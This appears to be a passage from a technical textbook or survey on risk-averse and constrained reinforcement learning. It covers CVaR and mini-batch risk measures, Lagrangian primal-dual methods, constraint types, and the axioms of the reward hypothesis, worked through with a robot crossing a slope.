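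Monotonicity and translation also guarantee that the risk-averse Bellman equation has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. Suppose two sets of guesses for the state values differ by at most 10 in any state. Adding 10 to every guess in one set makes it at least as high as the other in every state. Its score is then at least as high too, by monotonicity, and the addition raised that score by exactly 10, by translation. The original scores therefore differ by at most 10, and discounting with γ = 0.95 reduces the gap to at most 9.5. Choosing the best action can't widen it. Each further round shrinks the maximum gap by another 5%, so all starting guesses converge to the same values.

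### Risk aversion as robustness

Every coherent risk measure is also a worst case over a set of probability distributions. For rewards, the score is the lowest average return under any distribution in the set. One example is the second definition of CVaR, in which an opponent can make any outcome up to 1/α times as likely.

In the dynamic version, this applies to each transition. An agent that maximises a coherent measure therefore behaves like a risk-neutral agent that expects each transition to go somewhat worse than the model predicts. This should help if the model is slightly wrong in a direction that the set covers. However, the measures used here can only reweight outcomes that have nonzero probability under the model, so if the model gives a crash zero probability, reweighting doesn't change that.

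### Learning from the worst of N samples

Ordinary Q-learning estimates an average from single transitions, whose errors cancel out over many updates. This fails for most other risk measures because they aren't linear in the probabilities. On the slope, the shortcut has a CVaR of 52.5 at α = 0.2. If the robot applies CVaR to one trip at a time, it just gets that trip's return, 90 or −60, because the worst fifth of a single number is the number itself. These results average 82.5, so the robot learns the plain average instead of the CVaR.

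Patel and Ruszczyński avoid this problem with a *mini-batch* risk measure. From the same state and action, the simulator draws N next states independently, and the agent keeps the lowest of their values. The risk measure is the average of this lowest value over all possible batches, so the lowest value from a single batch is an unbiased estimate of it.

On the shortcut, a batch of N contains at least one crash with probability 1 − 0.95ᴺ, and this probability becomes the weight on a crash. The detour scores 70 whatever the batch size.

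| N | Weight on a crash | Score of the shortcut | Highest crash probability accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 82.5 | 13.3% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 75.4 | 6.9% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 68.6 | 4.7% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 29.8 | 1.4% |

The robot switches to the detour at N = 3. As N grows, the measure approaches the worst case.

With N = 2, the measure equals the average outcome minus half the average gap between two independent outcomes. Two trips by the shortcut differ by 150 points when exactly one of them crashes, which has a probability of 9.5%, so the average gap is 14.25. Half of that is about 7.1, so the measure is 82.5 − 7.1 = 75.4. It is also a weighted average of CVaR over every level α from 0 to 1, with weight 2α, so mild levels count more than extreme ones. Ruszczyński and Yang (2023), in *Risk-Averse Control of Markov Systems with Value Function Learning*, show that using N = 2 at most doubles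 the probability of a transition.

This mild caution matters more when a crash would also end the robot's later missions. The risk-neutral robot takes the shortcut on each of its last four missions. With N = 2, the risk of a crash reduces the later missions' value by 9.75% instead of 5%, so the shortcut is worth taking only if that value is below about 55 points. A single later mission is worth 75 points, so the robot takes the shortcut only on its last mission.

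A physical robot can't easily use this method, because it would have to return to the same state and try the same action again. Other methods need only one observed transition at a time. Ruszczyński and Zhang note that CVaR can be used with such methods if the agent chooses z, the threshold from which CVaR measures shortfalls, as though it were part of the action.

*Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (Luo and Delage, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns dynamic CVaR by updating two estimates after every transition, a fast one for the threshold and a slow one for CVaR itself. The *expectile*, a kind of average in which shortfalls count more than gains, needs only one estimate. Its update is Q-learning with a larger correction when the outcome is below the current estimate than when it is above. On the slope, the robot takes the detour once shortfalls count about 2.9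 times as much as gains.

### The learning target

Patel and Ruszczyński put the mini-batch measure into deep Q-learning. They write the problem in costs, but in rewards, the network's target for action a in state s is

target = r + γ · [ (1 − κ) · mean of V(s′₁), …, V(s′_N) + κ · lowest of V(s′₁), …, V(s′_N) ]

The states s′₁ to s′_N are the sampled next states, and V is the network's current estimate of a state's value. The setting κ (kappa), between 0 and 1, controls how much the agent relies on the lowest value. Suppose r = −2, γ = 0.95 and the two sampled states have estimated values of 200 and 150. The target is 164.25 with κ = 0 and 140.5 with κ = 1. Training moves the network's estimate of Q(s, a) towards the target.

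In the experiments N is 2 and κ is 1, so the mean drops out and the target uses only the lower value.

Computing V takes two networks. The current network picks the best action in each sampled state, and an older copy estimates that action's value. With only one network, the agent would tend to pick actions whose values it had overestimated and then use those same estimates to compute V. The older copy makes different errors, which reduces the overestimation.

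Taking the lowest of N estimates introduces an error in the other direction, because random errors tend to make the lowest estimate too low even if the estimates are right on average. Patel and Ruszczyński regard this extra pessimism as harmless in a method meant to be cautious. But some of the agent's caution may then come from poor estimates rather than real danger.

### Collecting and delivering data

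The robot moves on a grid with obstacles. It has to visit every collection point to gather data and deliver the data at transmission points. Each visit yields either a large or a small payload, at random. A delivery earns a reward equal to the payload, and each move carries a larger penalty when the robot holds more data. The mission ends when the robot has visited every collection point and delivered everything, or when it is destroyed.

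The robot has a probability δ of being destroyed at every step, whatever it does. Unlike the slope, this problem has no dangerous area to avoid. The robot can only change how many steps it takes and how much undelivered data it carries during them. With δ = 5%, a payload of 100 points is worth 90 on average if delivery is two steps away and 60 if it is ten. With δ = 10%, these figures drop to 81 and 35.

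The agent decides only whether to head for the nearest unvisited collection point or the nearest transmission point. A standard shortest-path algorithm then works out the moves. Patel and Ruszczyński first tried training one network to handle both the decisions and the moves, but this never produced a workable policy.

They also had to choose the network's ten inputs by hand. These are numbers such as the current payload, the distance to the nearest transmission point and the fraction of collection points still to visit, and none of them depends on the size of the map. A network trained on a full description of the map completed 95% of missions on new 7 × 7 maps when nothing could destroy the robot, but it couldn't run on a 12 × 12 map because its input had the wrong size. With the ten inputs, the network completed every mission on both sizes.

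### Results on 300 new maps

Patel and Ruszczyński trained each agent with γ = 0.95 and tested it on 300 unseen maps of 10 × 10 cells. Each map had 14 collection points, three transmission points and eight obstacles. They ran the test with a 0%, 5% and 10% chance of destruction per step.

They report the mean reward and the *upper semideviation*, which is the average amount by which a run's loss exceeds the mean loss, counting runs that don't exceed it as zero. On the slope, the shortcut has an upper semideviation of 7.1, because a crash happens 5% of the time and is 142.5 points worse than average.

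| Policy | No destruction: mean | Semideviation | 5% per step: mean | Semideviation | 10% per step: mean | Semideviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral (N = 1) | 229.29 | 742.44 | 127.18 | 211.12 | 38.03 | 122.26 |
| Risk-averse (N = 2) | 219.99 | 719.13 | 129.41 | 186.22 | 51.65 | 111.70 |
| Threshold rule | 61.79 | 805.35 | −66.66 | 212.20 | −98.41 | 118.58 |

Risk aversion lowers the mean reward by 4% and the semideviation by 3% when the robot cannot be destroyed. If it can be destroyed, risk aversion still lowers the semideviation but raises the mean reward, by 1.8% when the chance of destruction is 5% per step and by 36% when it is 10%.

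The threshold rule is a hand-written policy that Patel and Ruszczyński describe as conservative. It sends the robot to transmit when

distance to next collection point ≥ 2,000 × distance to transmitter / payload

The rule's mean reward is far lower than either trained agent's, and its semideviation is the highest in two of the three tests. However, a high threshold makes the robot deliver less readily. With a payload of 100 and a transmitter one step away, the robot would keep collecting unless the next collection point were at least 20 steps away, which is not cautious for a robot that may lose everything it carries. The rule also works best with a threshold tuned to each map, so using a single threshold for all 300 makes it a weak baseline.

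The differences between the trained agents are small compared with the spread of the results. The standard deviation is always at least twice the semideviation, so if each figure comes from one run per map, the risk-neutral agent's mean at 10% has a standard error of at least 14 points, and the gain from caution is 13.6. At 5%, the standard error is at least 24 points and the gain is 2.2. Both agents faced the same maps, so a map-by-map comparison could be much more precise, but Patel and Ruszczyński don't report one. They also give no error bars and don't say whether they trained either agent more than once. A second training run might change the results by more than the difference between N = 1 and N = 2.

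### Why caution may have raised the average

The agent trained to care about bad outcomes beat the risk-neutral agent even on average, which Patel and Ruszczyński attribute to a mismatch between training and testing. They never simulated destruction in training. Instead, they accounted for it through the discount factor, which is exactly equivalent only for a risk-neutral agent. The tests with destruction therefore differed from the training model, and a coherent risk measure protects against a range of such differences.

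This can't be the whole explanation. At 5% destruction per step, a discount factor of 0.95 gives the risk-neutral agent the right weights on future rewards. If it had learned perfectly and the costs in training had matched those in the test, no other policy could have had a higher mean. So its small deficit at 5% must come from chance, imperfect learning or differences in costs. For example, training reduced each movement cost by 5% to allow for destruction, while the tests with destruction applied the full cost.

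At 10%, the risk-neutral agent uses too low a rate. It values a payload ten steps from delivery at 60% of its worth instead of the true 35%, so it will tend to carry data for too long. Anything that makes it deliver sooner should raise its average.

The risk-averse agent did deliver sooner. In sample runs, it used the nearest transmission point rather than making long trips with a large payload. But this can't have been a direct response to the danger of destruction, because the robot survived every step in training. It therefore survived in both of the sampled next states, and taking the lower of their values couldn't give destruction extra weight. The crash-averse driving agent of Löhr and colleagues failed for the same reason when its records contained no crashes.

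Only the size of each payload remained random in training. Taking the lower of two samples made the agent pessimistic about what it would find at the next collection point. This probably made it less willing to delay a delivery to collect more, which also happens to be the right response to a higher risk of destruction.

Ruszczyński and Yang suggest another explanation. In an earlier version of the task, with a simpler model of the state values, the policies learned with N = 2 also frequently beat the risk-neutral ones. They think caution compensated for errors in the estimated values. One result in the later study may support this explanation. On a single small map where nothing could destroy the robot, the risk-averse agent still had the higher mean reward, 136 to 123.

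Simulating destruction in training would have made the N = 2 agent much more cautious. If a destroyed robot is worth zero and a surviving one is worth V, the lower of two samples is V only when the robot survives in both, with probability 0.95² = 0.9025. As long as V is positive, the agent should then discount by 0.9025 per step instead of 0.95. Over ten steps, that leaves 36% of a payload's value instead of 60%. Patel and Ruszczyński, who suggest simulating destruction in future work, call the discrepancy modest for N = 2, but it compounds over a long trip. An agent trained this way would behave as if the rate of destruction were 9.75%, very close to the rate in the 10% test.

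A simpler comparison, with a risk-neutral agent trained at γ = 0.9, is also missing. A designer who knows that the rate is 10% can train such an agent. Risk aversion would be most useful when the designer doesn't know the rate. Testing that would require comparing the N = 2 agent with risk-neutral agents trained at several assumed rates.

### Guarantees for simpler versions

Patel and Ruszczyński have no proof that their method converges. The equation has a unique solution, but a neural network may not find it. Convergence results exist for *linear* models, in which an estimated value is a weighted sum of fixed features, but these results don't cover the settings of the robot study.

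Ruszczyński and Yang prove that repeated updates settle on the value of a fixed policy when the measure doesn't distort the probabilities too much. If the designer mixes the worst of two samples with the plain average, a weight of c on the worst of two is safe when

γ · √(1 + c) < 1

With γ = 0.95, this condition allows a weight of up to about 11%, but the robot study used 100%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training may still converge at higher weights.

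Ruszczyński and Zhang prove a bound on the *regret* of a linear method that learns while acting, in tasks with a fixed number of steps H. Regret is the total amount by which the agent falls short of the best policy during training. The bound grows as √K over K episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. However, the bound also contains the factor Nᴴ⁻¹. With N = 2, this factor is 512 for a 10-step task, as long as the shortcut on the slope, and about 537 million for a 30-step task, as long as the detour.

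## Limiting the probability of failure with constraints

With a risk measure, the designer chooses a setting such as α or N and then finds out what crash probability results. Many designers would rather set the crash probability first. On the slope, for example, the owner might accept losing one robot in every 100 trips.

### A limit and its price

The standard model for such a problem is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). It adds a second signal to the MDP, called the cost, and the agent has to keep its expected total cost below a limit d:

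maximise E[G] subject to E[C] ≤ d

G is the return, as before, and C is the total cost of an episode. On the slope, the cost is 1 when the robot enters the failure state and 0 otherwise. As *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, the expected cost of an absorbing failure state then equals the probability of failure if the cost is not discounted. The owner's limit is therefore d = 0.01. The rewards are unchanged, including the 50-point penalty for a crash.

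The shortcut exceeds this limit, with a crash probability of 5%, while the robot never crashes on the detour. The robot gets the highest expected return within the limit by choosing between the two routes at random. If it takes the shortcut with probability q, it crashes with probability 0.05q, so q can be at most 0.2. Taking the shortcut one time in five gives an expected return of 0.2 × 82.5 + 0.8 × 70 = 72.5, which is 2.5 points more than always taking the detour.

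Every ordinary MDP of the kind used here has a deterministic optimal policy. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this is not always true when there is a limit on cost. The randomness can still be simple. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) studies sensors that report to a distant receiver under a limit on how often they transmit, and proves that the optimal policy in that setting is at most a random mixture of two deterministic policies.

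The usual way to solve a CMDP is to turn the limit into a price. The *Lagrangian* combines the reward and the cost in one score:

L(π, λ) = E[G] − λ · (E[C] − d)

Here π is the policy and λ (lambda), the *Lagrange multiplier*, is the penalty per unit of cost. The agent chooses π to maximize L, and an imaginary opponent chooses λ ≥ 0 to minimize it. If the policy breaks the limit, the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ. If the policy stays below the limit, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, and L then equals the expected return. The agent therefore does best by choosing the policy with the highest expected return among those that respect the limit.

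On the slope, the shortcut scores 82.5 − 0.04λ and the detour scores 70 + 0.01λ. They are equal at λ = 250, where both score 72.5. Adding this value to the existing crash penalty of 50 gives 300, the penalty at which the risk-neutral robot was indifferent between the routes. The multiplier also measures how much the owner's best expected return would rise if the limit were loosened. Raising the limit from 1% to 2% would add 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 points.

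At a penalty of 250, however, every mixture of the two routes has the same score, so no fixed penalty singles out the policy the owner wants. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that one can find the right penalty multiplier and then solve an ordinary MDP. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives an example in which the only optimal policy chooses one action with probability 2/3, whereas solving the problem with a fixed penalty often yields a deterministic policy.

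### Learning the price

A learning agent knows neither the crash probabilities nor the right price, so it adjusts the price and the policy together. This is called *primal-dual* learning. One round goes as follows:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes and averages the cost.
2. The algorithm compares this average, Ĉ, with the limit d.
3. It raises the multiplier if the cost was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below, but never below zero: λ ← max(0, λ + η · (Ĉ − d)).
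4. It updates the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning method, using r − λc as the reward for each step, where c is the cost of that step.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for breaking the constraint. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) recommends changing it more slowly than the policy, so that the agent has time to adapt to each new penalty.

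Suppose that the robot on the slope starts with λ = 0 and η = 600, that its estimates of cost are exact and that it always finds the best route at the current price. It begins with the shortcut, whose crash probability is 4 percentage points above the limit, so λ rises by 24 per round. After 11 rounds λ is 264 and the robot switches to the detour. Its crash probability is now 1 percentage point below the limit, so λ falls by 6 per round until it drops below 250. From then on, the same five rounds repeat forever:

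| λ | Route | Crash probability | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 246 | Shortcut | 5% | +24 |
| 270 | Detour | 0% | −6 |
| 264 | Detour | 0% | −6 |
| 258 | Detour | 0% | −6 |
| 252 | Detour | 0% | −6 |

Over these rounds the robot takes the shortcut exactly one time in five, which is the correct rate, but it never learns a policy that does this. If the designer stops training and deploys the latest policy, the robot will either always take the shortcut, at five times the permitted risk, or always take the detour.

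The same thing happens in larger problems. Moskovitz and colleagues explain that standard theory guarantees that the average of the policies over training approaches the best one, but not that the last policy does. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Learning looked smooth when averaged over several training runs, but within a single run the robot switched back and forth between walking normally and lying on the ground. Averaging the parameters of the neural networks doesn't help, because a network with averaged parameters may not behave like a mixture of the original policies.

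Their remedy replaces each gradient (the direction of the next update) with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This makes the policy and the multiplier each adjust for the other's expected change, so the cycle spirals inwards. Both updates must use the correction, because correcting only one can leave the cycle in place. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that the last policy then converges in the idealised problem, and found that it also did so in experiments with neural networks.

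*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses ideas from control engineering. It treats the cost as a quantity to regulate, as a thermostat regulates temperature, and estimates disturbances to compensate for them. This reduced oscillation in simulation.

Random variation in the number of crashes makes the problem worse. If a policy crashes on exactly 1% of trips, a batch of 100 trips has a 37% chance of containing no crashes, which lowers the penalty for crashing, and a 26% chance of containing two or more, which raises it.

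Primal-dual learning also breaks the limit during training before it meets it. With 100 trips per round, the robot in the example would crash about 55 times before it first tried the detour. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that aims to respect the limit throughout training. Each update stays as close as possible to the direction that improves the reward most, while controlling how the cost changes. The cost may rise a little when the policy is well inside the limit, but less as the policy approaches it, and the cost must fall if the policy has broken the limit.

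If the first policy is safe, then with high probability any later violation of the constraint stays below a bound that shrinks as the estimates improve. But the estimates require a lot of data. If the crash limit is 1% and the error in each update must be at most one percentage point with 99.9% probability, the formula requires at least 160,000 trips per update. Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real humanoid robot and a small drone without further training, although their implementation did not meet all the theory's assumptions.

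### Gambling up to the limit

The robot that takes the shortcut one time in five meets the owner's limit, but the owner may still object to it. The chance of a crash is 1% before the robot randomly picks a route, but rises to 5% if it picks the shortcut. An owner running a thousand trips may not care how the ten expected crashes are distributed among them. A passenger on a trip that takes the shortcut would probably care a great deal. For passengers, it makes more sense to limit the risk of each route the robot may choose, which here would leave only the detour.

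Within the limit, only a penalty in the reward discourages the robot from taking risks. If the shortcut's expected return were just 0.1 points higher than the detour's, the best policy would still take the shortcut one time in five, accepting a 1% chance of a crash for an average gain of 0.02 points. If it were 10,000 points higher, the robot would take the shortcut no more often. A designer who wants the robot to weigh the benefit against the danger needs a realistic crash penalty in the reward as well as a limit.

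The period the limit covers matters too. At 1% per trip, the owner has a 63% chance of losing the robot within 100 trips. A 1% limit over all 100 trips would allow the robot to take the shortcut on only about one trip in 500.

### Four things a limit can apply to

On the slope, cost is all or nothing because a robot either crashes or doesn't. In most tasks, cost builds up over an episode, and the designer has to decide which feature of the total to limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common types of constraint. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of simulated robot tasks, says the most widely used type is a limit on expected total cost. In its tasks, a policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode is below 25.

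Very different policies can have the same expected cost. Suppose that an episode lasts 1,000 steps and that each step inside a hazard adds 1 to the cost. Policy A spends 25 steps inside hazards in every episode. Policy B avoids hazards in 39 episodes out of 40 and spends the whole of the fortieth inside one. Both have an expected cost of 25 per episode.

| Limit | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
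| Expected cost at most 25 | 25: passes | 25: passes |
| Probability of any violation at most 5% | 100%: fails | 2.5%: passes |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of episodes at most 100 | 25: passes | 500: fails |
| Cost never above 25 | 25: passes | 1,000: fails |
| No violation ever | Fails | Fails |

If the cost represents tyre wear, it makes sense to limit the expected cost. If any contact injures someone, policy A is far worse than policy B. If the harm grows with time spent in the hazard, as with overheating, policy B may be worse.

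Limits on the *probability of failure* are harder to handle directly, because the agent has to count each episode once, however many violations it contains. One common approach relies on an inequality that Wachi and colleagues describe:

probability of ever entering an unsafe state ≤ expected number of steps in unsafe states

A limit of 0.01 on the right-hand side guarantees a failure probability of at most 1%, but it can also rule out policies that fail less often than that. If a robot slides through unsafe ground in one episode out of 1,000 and spends 20 steps there each time, the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 0.02. The policy breaks the limit even though its failure probability is only 0.1%. Mestres and colleagues make the more general point that a limit on expected cost can guarantee a limit on the probability of failure if the cost function is suitable, but the two limits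 are not equivalent.

The guarantee no longer holds if the designer discounts the cost, because a policy that is certain to crash can then meet the limit if the crash comes late enough.

Limits on the *tail* of the cost use CVaR, here the average cost over the worst episodes. On the slope, a fifth of the worst 5% of trips under the 1% policy end in a crash, so limiting the average cost of those trips to 0.2 is the same as limiting the probability of a crash to 1%. The two kinds of limit differ only when some failures cost more than others. Tail limits usually require the agent to remember past costs, for the same reason that static CVaR does, so *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) adds a running total of those costs to the state.

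The strictest limits must hold in every episode with probability 1. *Saute RL* (2022) enforces such a limit on total cost by adding the remaining budget to the state and giving an infinite penalty, or in practice a very large one, for exhausting it. The agent can then act differently with 3 units left than with 20. On the slope, if the budget is less than the cost of one crash, the robot can only take the detour, which has a return of 70.

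### Planning with a risk budget

*Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) studies nearly the same problem as the slope example. Its agent maximises expected return while keeping the probability of ever entering a failure state below a limit Δ (delta). Earlier work had mostly considered deterministic policies, which can have lower expected returns than randomised ones.

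The agent has to update Δ as it goes. In one of their examples, Δ is 60% and the agent takes an action that leads to failure half the time. If the agent survives and its risk from then on is r, the total risk is 0.5 + 0.5r, so r can be at most 20%. The limit falls from 60% to 20% because the risk of the first action counts towards the total even if the agent survives it.

The robot on the slope must keep track of its risk in the same way. Its 1% risk of failure is an average over trips, with a 5% risk on the one trip in five when it draws "shortcut" and none on the other four. If it drew "detour" and then applied the 1% limit afresh, it could draw again, and if it kept doing this, it would end up taking the shortcut on every trip.

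Their algorithm, RAlph, builds on AlphaZero, the program that learned to play chess and Go by combining search with learned predictions. Before each move, RAlph simulates a tree of possible futures. A predictor trained on earlier episodes estimates the return and risk beyond the end of each branch. RAlph then solves a set of linear equations and inequalities to find the action probabilities that maximize expected return while keeping the estimated risk within Δ. Because the predictor can be wrong, the true risk may exceed Δ.

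Brázdil and colleagues tested RAlph in mazes where a robot collects gold and each trap has a small chance of destroying it. In the smallest maze, the average return rose with the permitted risk:

| Risk limit | Actual risk | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 40.0 |
| 10% | 9.4% | 46.8 |
| 25% | 19.6% | 52.4 |

In one maze where the limit on the probability of failure was zero, the robot could not drive straight to the gold, because a random sideways slip might have put it in a trap. After some tuning, RAlph found a solution in which the robot drove in circles through four safe cells until a slip carried it past the trap.

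In a maze with about 6.5 million states, RAlph earned 1,311 points with a 10% risk limit. Without a limit, it took more risk and earned 1,276. In theory, an agent without a limit should do at least as well, since it can choose any policy the limited one can. Brázdil and colleagues suggest that a limit can speed up the search by keeping it away from dangerous parts of the maze.

In another maze, an older algorithm without the predictor destroyed the robot in 65% of episodes despite a risk limit of zero, because it ran out of time before finding a good plan. RAlph never destroyed the robot in that maze.

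### Aiming for no violations at all

If any violation is a catastrophe, the natural limit on cost is zero. Cost can't be negative, so it is never below this limit, and the multiplier can rise but never fall. This does no harm on the slope, because the multiplier stops rising once the robot takes the detour, where it never crashes. But in a task where even a good policy has occasional accidents during training, the multiplier keeps rising until the agent's objective is almost entirely to avoid cost.

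*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) proposes a method for this case that uses no multiplier. It builds on trust-region methods, which restrict how far the policy may change in one update. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an earlier trust-region method, looks for the best policy that meets the cost limit and is reachable in one update. If there is none, it uses the whole update to reduce cost and ignores reward.

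Constrained policy optimization (CPO) can teach an agent to avoid a state when it should have learned to act safely there. In an example from Wagner and colleagues, the reward lies beyond a state in which one action is dangerous and another is safe. An agent that sometimes takes the dangerous action can reduce its cost by visiting the state less often or by learning to take the safe action there. An agent trained with CPO never increases its visits to the state, so it never earns the full reward.

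SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve at least a fraction β of the largest cost reduction that one update can make, which leaves room to improve reward as well. If the expected cost is 10 and one update could lower it to 6, then with β = 0.75 the new policy must have an expected cost of at most 7. Wagner and colleagues prove that, in a finite MDP with exact updates, any β below 1 leads to the lowest possible cost and to the highest reward available at that cost. The practical algorithm approximates these updates by combining the step that most improves reward with the step that most reduces cost.

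They tested SB-TRPO on Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, and set the cost limit of every competing method to zero. The table compares SB-TRPO with CPO. "Safe reward" is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

| Task | SB-TRPO: episodes without violation | SB-TRPO: safe reward | CPO: episodes without violation | CPO: safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
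| Hopper Velocity | 100% | 860 | 100% | 880 |
| Car Circle | 99% | 7.5 | 99% | 0.96 |
| Point Push | 79% | 0.33 | 77% | −1.2 |
| Point Goal | 68% | 1.6 | 86% | −1.3 |
| Car Goal | 66% | 1.4 | 82% | −0.73 |

On the first three tasks, SB-TRPO is about as safe as CPO, and on two of them it gets much more reward. On the two Goal tasks, where a robot drives to targets among hazards, CPO is safer but fails to do the job, while SB-TRPO succeeds but commits violations in about one episode in three. In theory the policy should reach zero violations, and this rate would be unacceptable for a robot that kills someone on contact. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues suspect this is because violations are too rare and the estimates too noisy, and they recommend adding separate safeguards when the robot is in use.

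Another experiment gave the competing methods a cost limit of 15 instead of zero. On the easier tasks, those methods used the allowance and became much less safe, with little gain in reward.

### Violations that shorten the future

A single discount factor can only stand for a danger that is the same everywhere. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the discount factor vary. Each violation reduces the weight of the current reward and of everything that comes later, as though the agent might have died at that point:

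Q(s, a) = w · [ r + b + γ · average of Q(s′, a′) ], with w = e^(−k·c)

Here c is the size of the violation, k sets how strongly violations count, and b is a constant bonus. Without a violation, w is 1. With k = 0.2, a violation of size 1 reduces the present reward and future rewards to 82% of their value, and five such violations reduce them to 37%. The simulated robot carries on after a violation, but its return is calculated as if it might have died.

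The bonus b acts as the Lagrange multiplier. Suppose a run stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, and the designer wants at least a certain probability that the agent is alive when the run stops. If the agent receives a bonus of b for every step it is alive, the expected bonus at the stopping step is b times the probability of being alive, so adding the bonus has the same effect as adding this term to the objective. A designer who wants a particular survival probability can still adjust b during training.

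In the simplest case on the slope, w is 1 until a crash and 0 afterwards. Suppose that γ = 0.99 and that a robot that reaches the base keeps collecting the bonus there. A robot that crashes at the end of the shortcut then loses about 90b points of future bonus. Discounting had made the shortcut worth 26.2 points more than the detour, so the robot takes the detour when the expected loss, 5% of 90b, is greater than 26.2. This requires b to be above about 5.8.

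Milosevic and colleagues first applied the method to walking in three simulated humanoids with 18, 22 and 90 muscles. The reward was 1 minus a measure of muscular effort. Violations included walking too fast or too slowly, hitting the ground with a force above 1.3 times body weight and straining the joints. The 1 in the reward already acts as a survival bonus, so they set b to zero and had no multiplier to train. They also trained the 22-muscle model to maximise survival alone. Its survival probability was 68%, compared with 69% under the normal reward, so a larger bonus would probably not have helped.

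Milosevic and colleagues compared the results with those of an earlier method that keeps adjusting the weight on effort during training. On a score out of 100 for resemblance to human walking, the two methods were nearly equal: 75.9 to 75.8, 70.1 to 69.3 and, on the largest model, 62.9 to 64.6. The new method trained more smoothly. It reached its best score on the largest model after 21 million steps, against 90 million for the older one, although they warn against treating this as a measure of learning speed. They also had to search extensively for good violation thresholds. The violations are signs of a poor gait, not crashes, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare disasters.

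The more cautious of the two algorithms met an expected cost limit of 25 on six of eight Safety Gymnasium tasks after a million steps, and its cost was often far below the limit. On the HalfCheetah running task, it earned 2,021 points at a cost of 1.6, while the same learning method without constraints earned 8,654 points at a cost of 979. The more aggressive algorithm met the limit on five tasks and usually earned more than the cautious one.

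The method does not generally enforce a cost budget, for two reasons. The first is that w depends only on the present state and action, not on the cost already incurred. Suppose the budget is 1 and two robots reach the same state, one having incurred no cost and the other a cost of 1. A further cost of 1 is acceptable for the first robot but not for the second, yet for any given action w is the same for both.

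The second reason is that w can't fall below zero, so beyond a certain size, a larger violation hardly lowers it further. If k = 0.2 and all the cost comes on the first step, a policy with a 10% chance of a violation of size 5 loses 6.3% of its survival probability, and so does a policy with a 6.3% chance of a violation of size 1,000. Yet their expected costs are 0.5 and 63. Treating the two policies as equal is reasonable if a violation means destruction, since a robot can be destroyed only once, but wrong if the cost measures harm that keeps adding up.

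The two criteria agree exactly when the cost accumulated by the random stopping moment follows an exponential distribution. In that case, limiting expected cost to d is the same as requiring a survival probability of at least 1/(1 + kd). Milosevic and colleagues checked this condition using policies trained without constraints. It held approximately for two running tasks, Ant and HalfCheetah, but failed for CarButton, in which a car has to press the right buttons among hazards. On CarButton, each of the five fixed values of k they tried gave a policy that either broke the cost limit or earned almost nothing.

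## Which attitudes to risk a reward function can express

Risk measures and cost limits change what the agent maximises. The reward hypothesis holds that any goal can be framed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. If it is right, these changes are never necessary, and a designer who wants a cautious robot only has to find the right reward function and can leave the agent risk-neutral.

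In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out exactly when this is true. They start with a goal, which is a preference ranking of gambles over *histories* (finite sequences of observations and actions). One policy is better than another if, from some time onwards, the histories it produces always rank higher under the goal. They then ask when some reward function would give the same ranking. The reward can depend only on the latest transition (a *Markov* reward), but the discount factor can vary between transitions.

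### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward function can express a goal if and only if the goal satisfies five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

*Completeness* means that the designer can rank any two gambles or call them equally good. Stochastic dominance is not complete, since neither route on the slope dominates the other. *Transitivity* means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Any criterion that gives each policy a single score satisfies both.

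*Independence* is more controversial. If the designer prefers A to B, they must also prefer a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds, whatever C is. CVaR violates this, for the same reason that it changed the robot's plan in the storm example. At α = 0.3, the robot takes the detour. Suppose a coin toss now decides whether it crosses the slope or does an easy job worth a guaranteed 200 points. The possibility of the easy job makes the robot switch to the shortcut, even though it won't be doing that job if it crosses the slope.

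A variance penalty violates independence too. With β = 0.012, the robot prefers a certain 170 points to a certain 70. But if it gets 70 points on 95% of trips either way, it prefers 70 to 170 on the other 5%, because the penalty for the added variance exceeds the gain in expected return.

*Continuity* means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. For the risk-neutral robot, an 86.7% chance of a successful shortcut, with a crash otherwise, is exactly as good as the detour. For a robot that maximises its worst case, no such gamble exists, because any chance of a crash makes the shortcut worse than the detour. An infinite penalty for a crash has the same effect.

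These four axioms guarantee that every history can be assigned a *utility*, a number chosen so that ranking gambles by their average utility matches the designer's ranking. The reward for a step could then be the change in utility it causes, but that change may depend on everything that happened before.

The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, removes this dependence. If the same transition t comes before two histories, it multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. Past events can therefore weaken a preference but never reverse it. With the empty history's utility set to zero, the axiom gives

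u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

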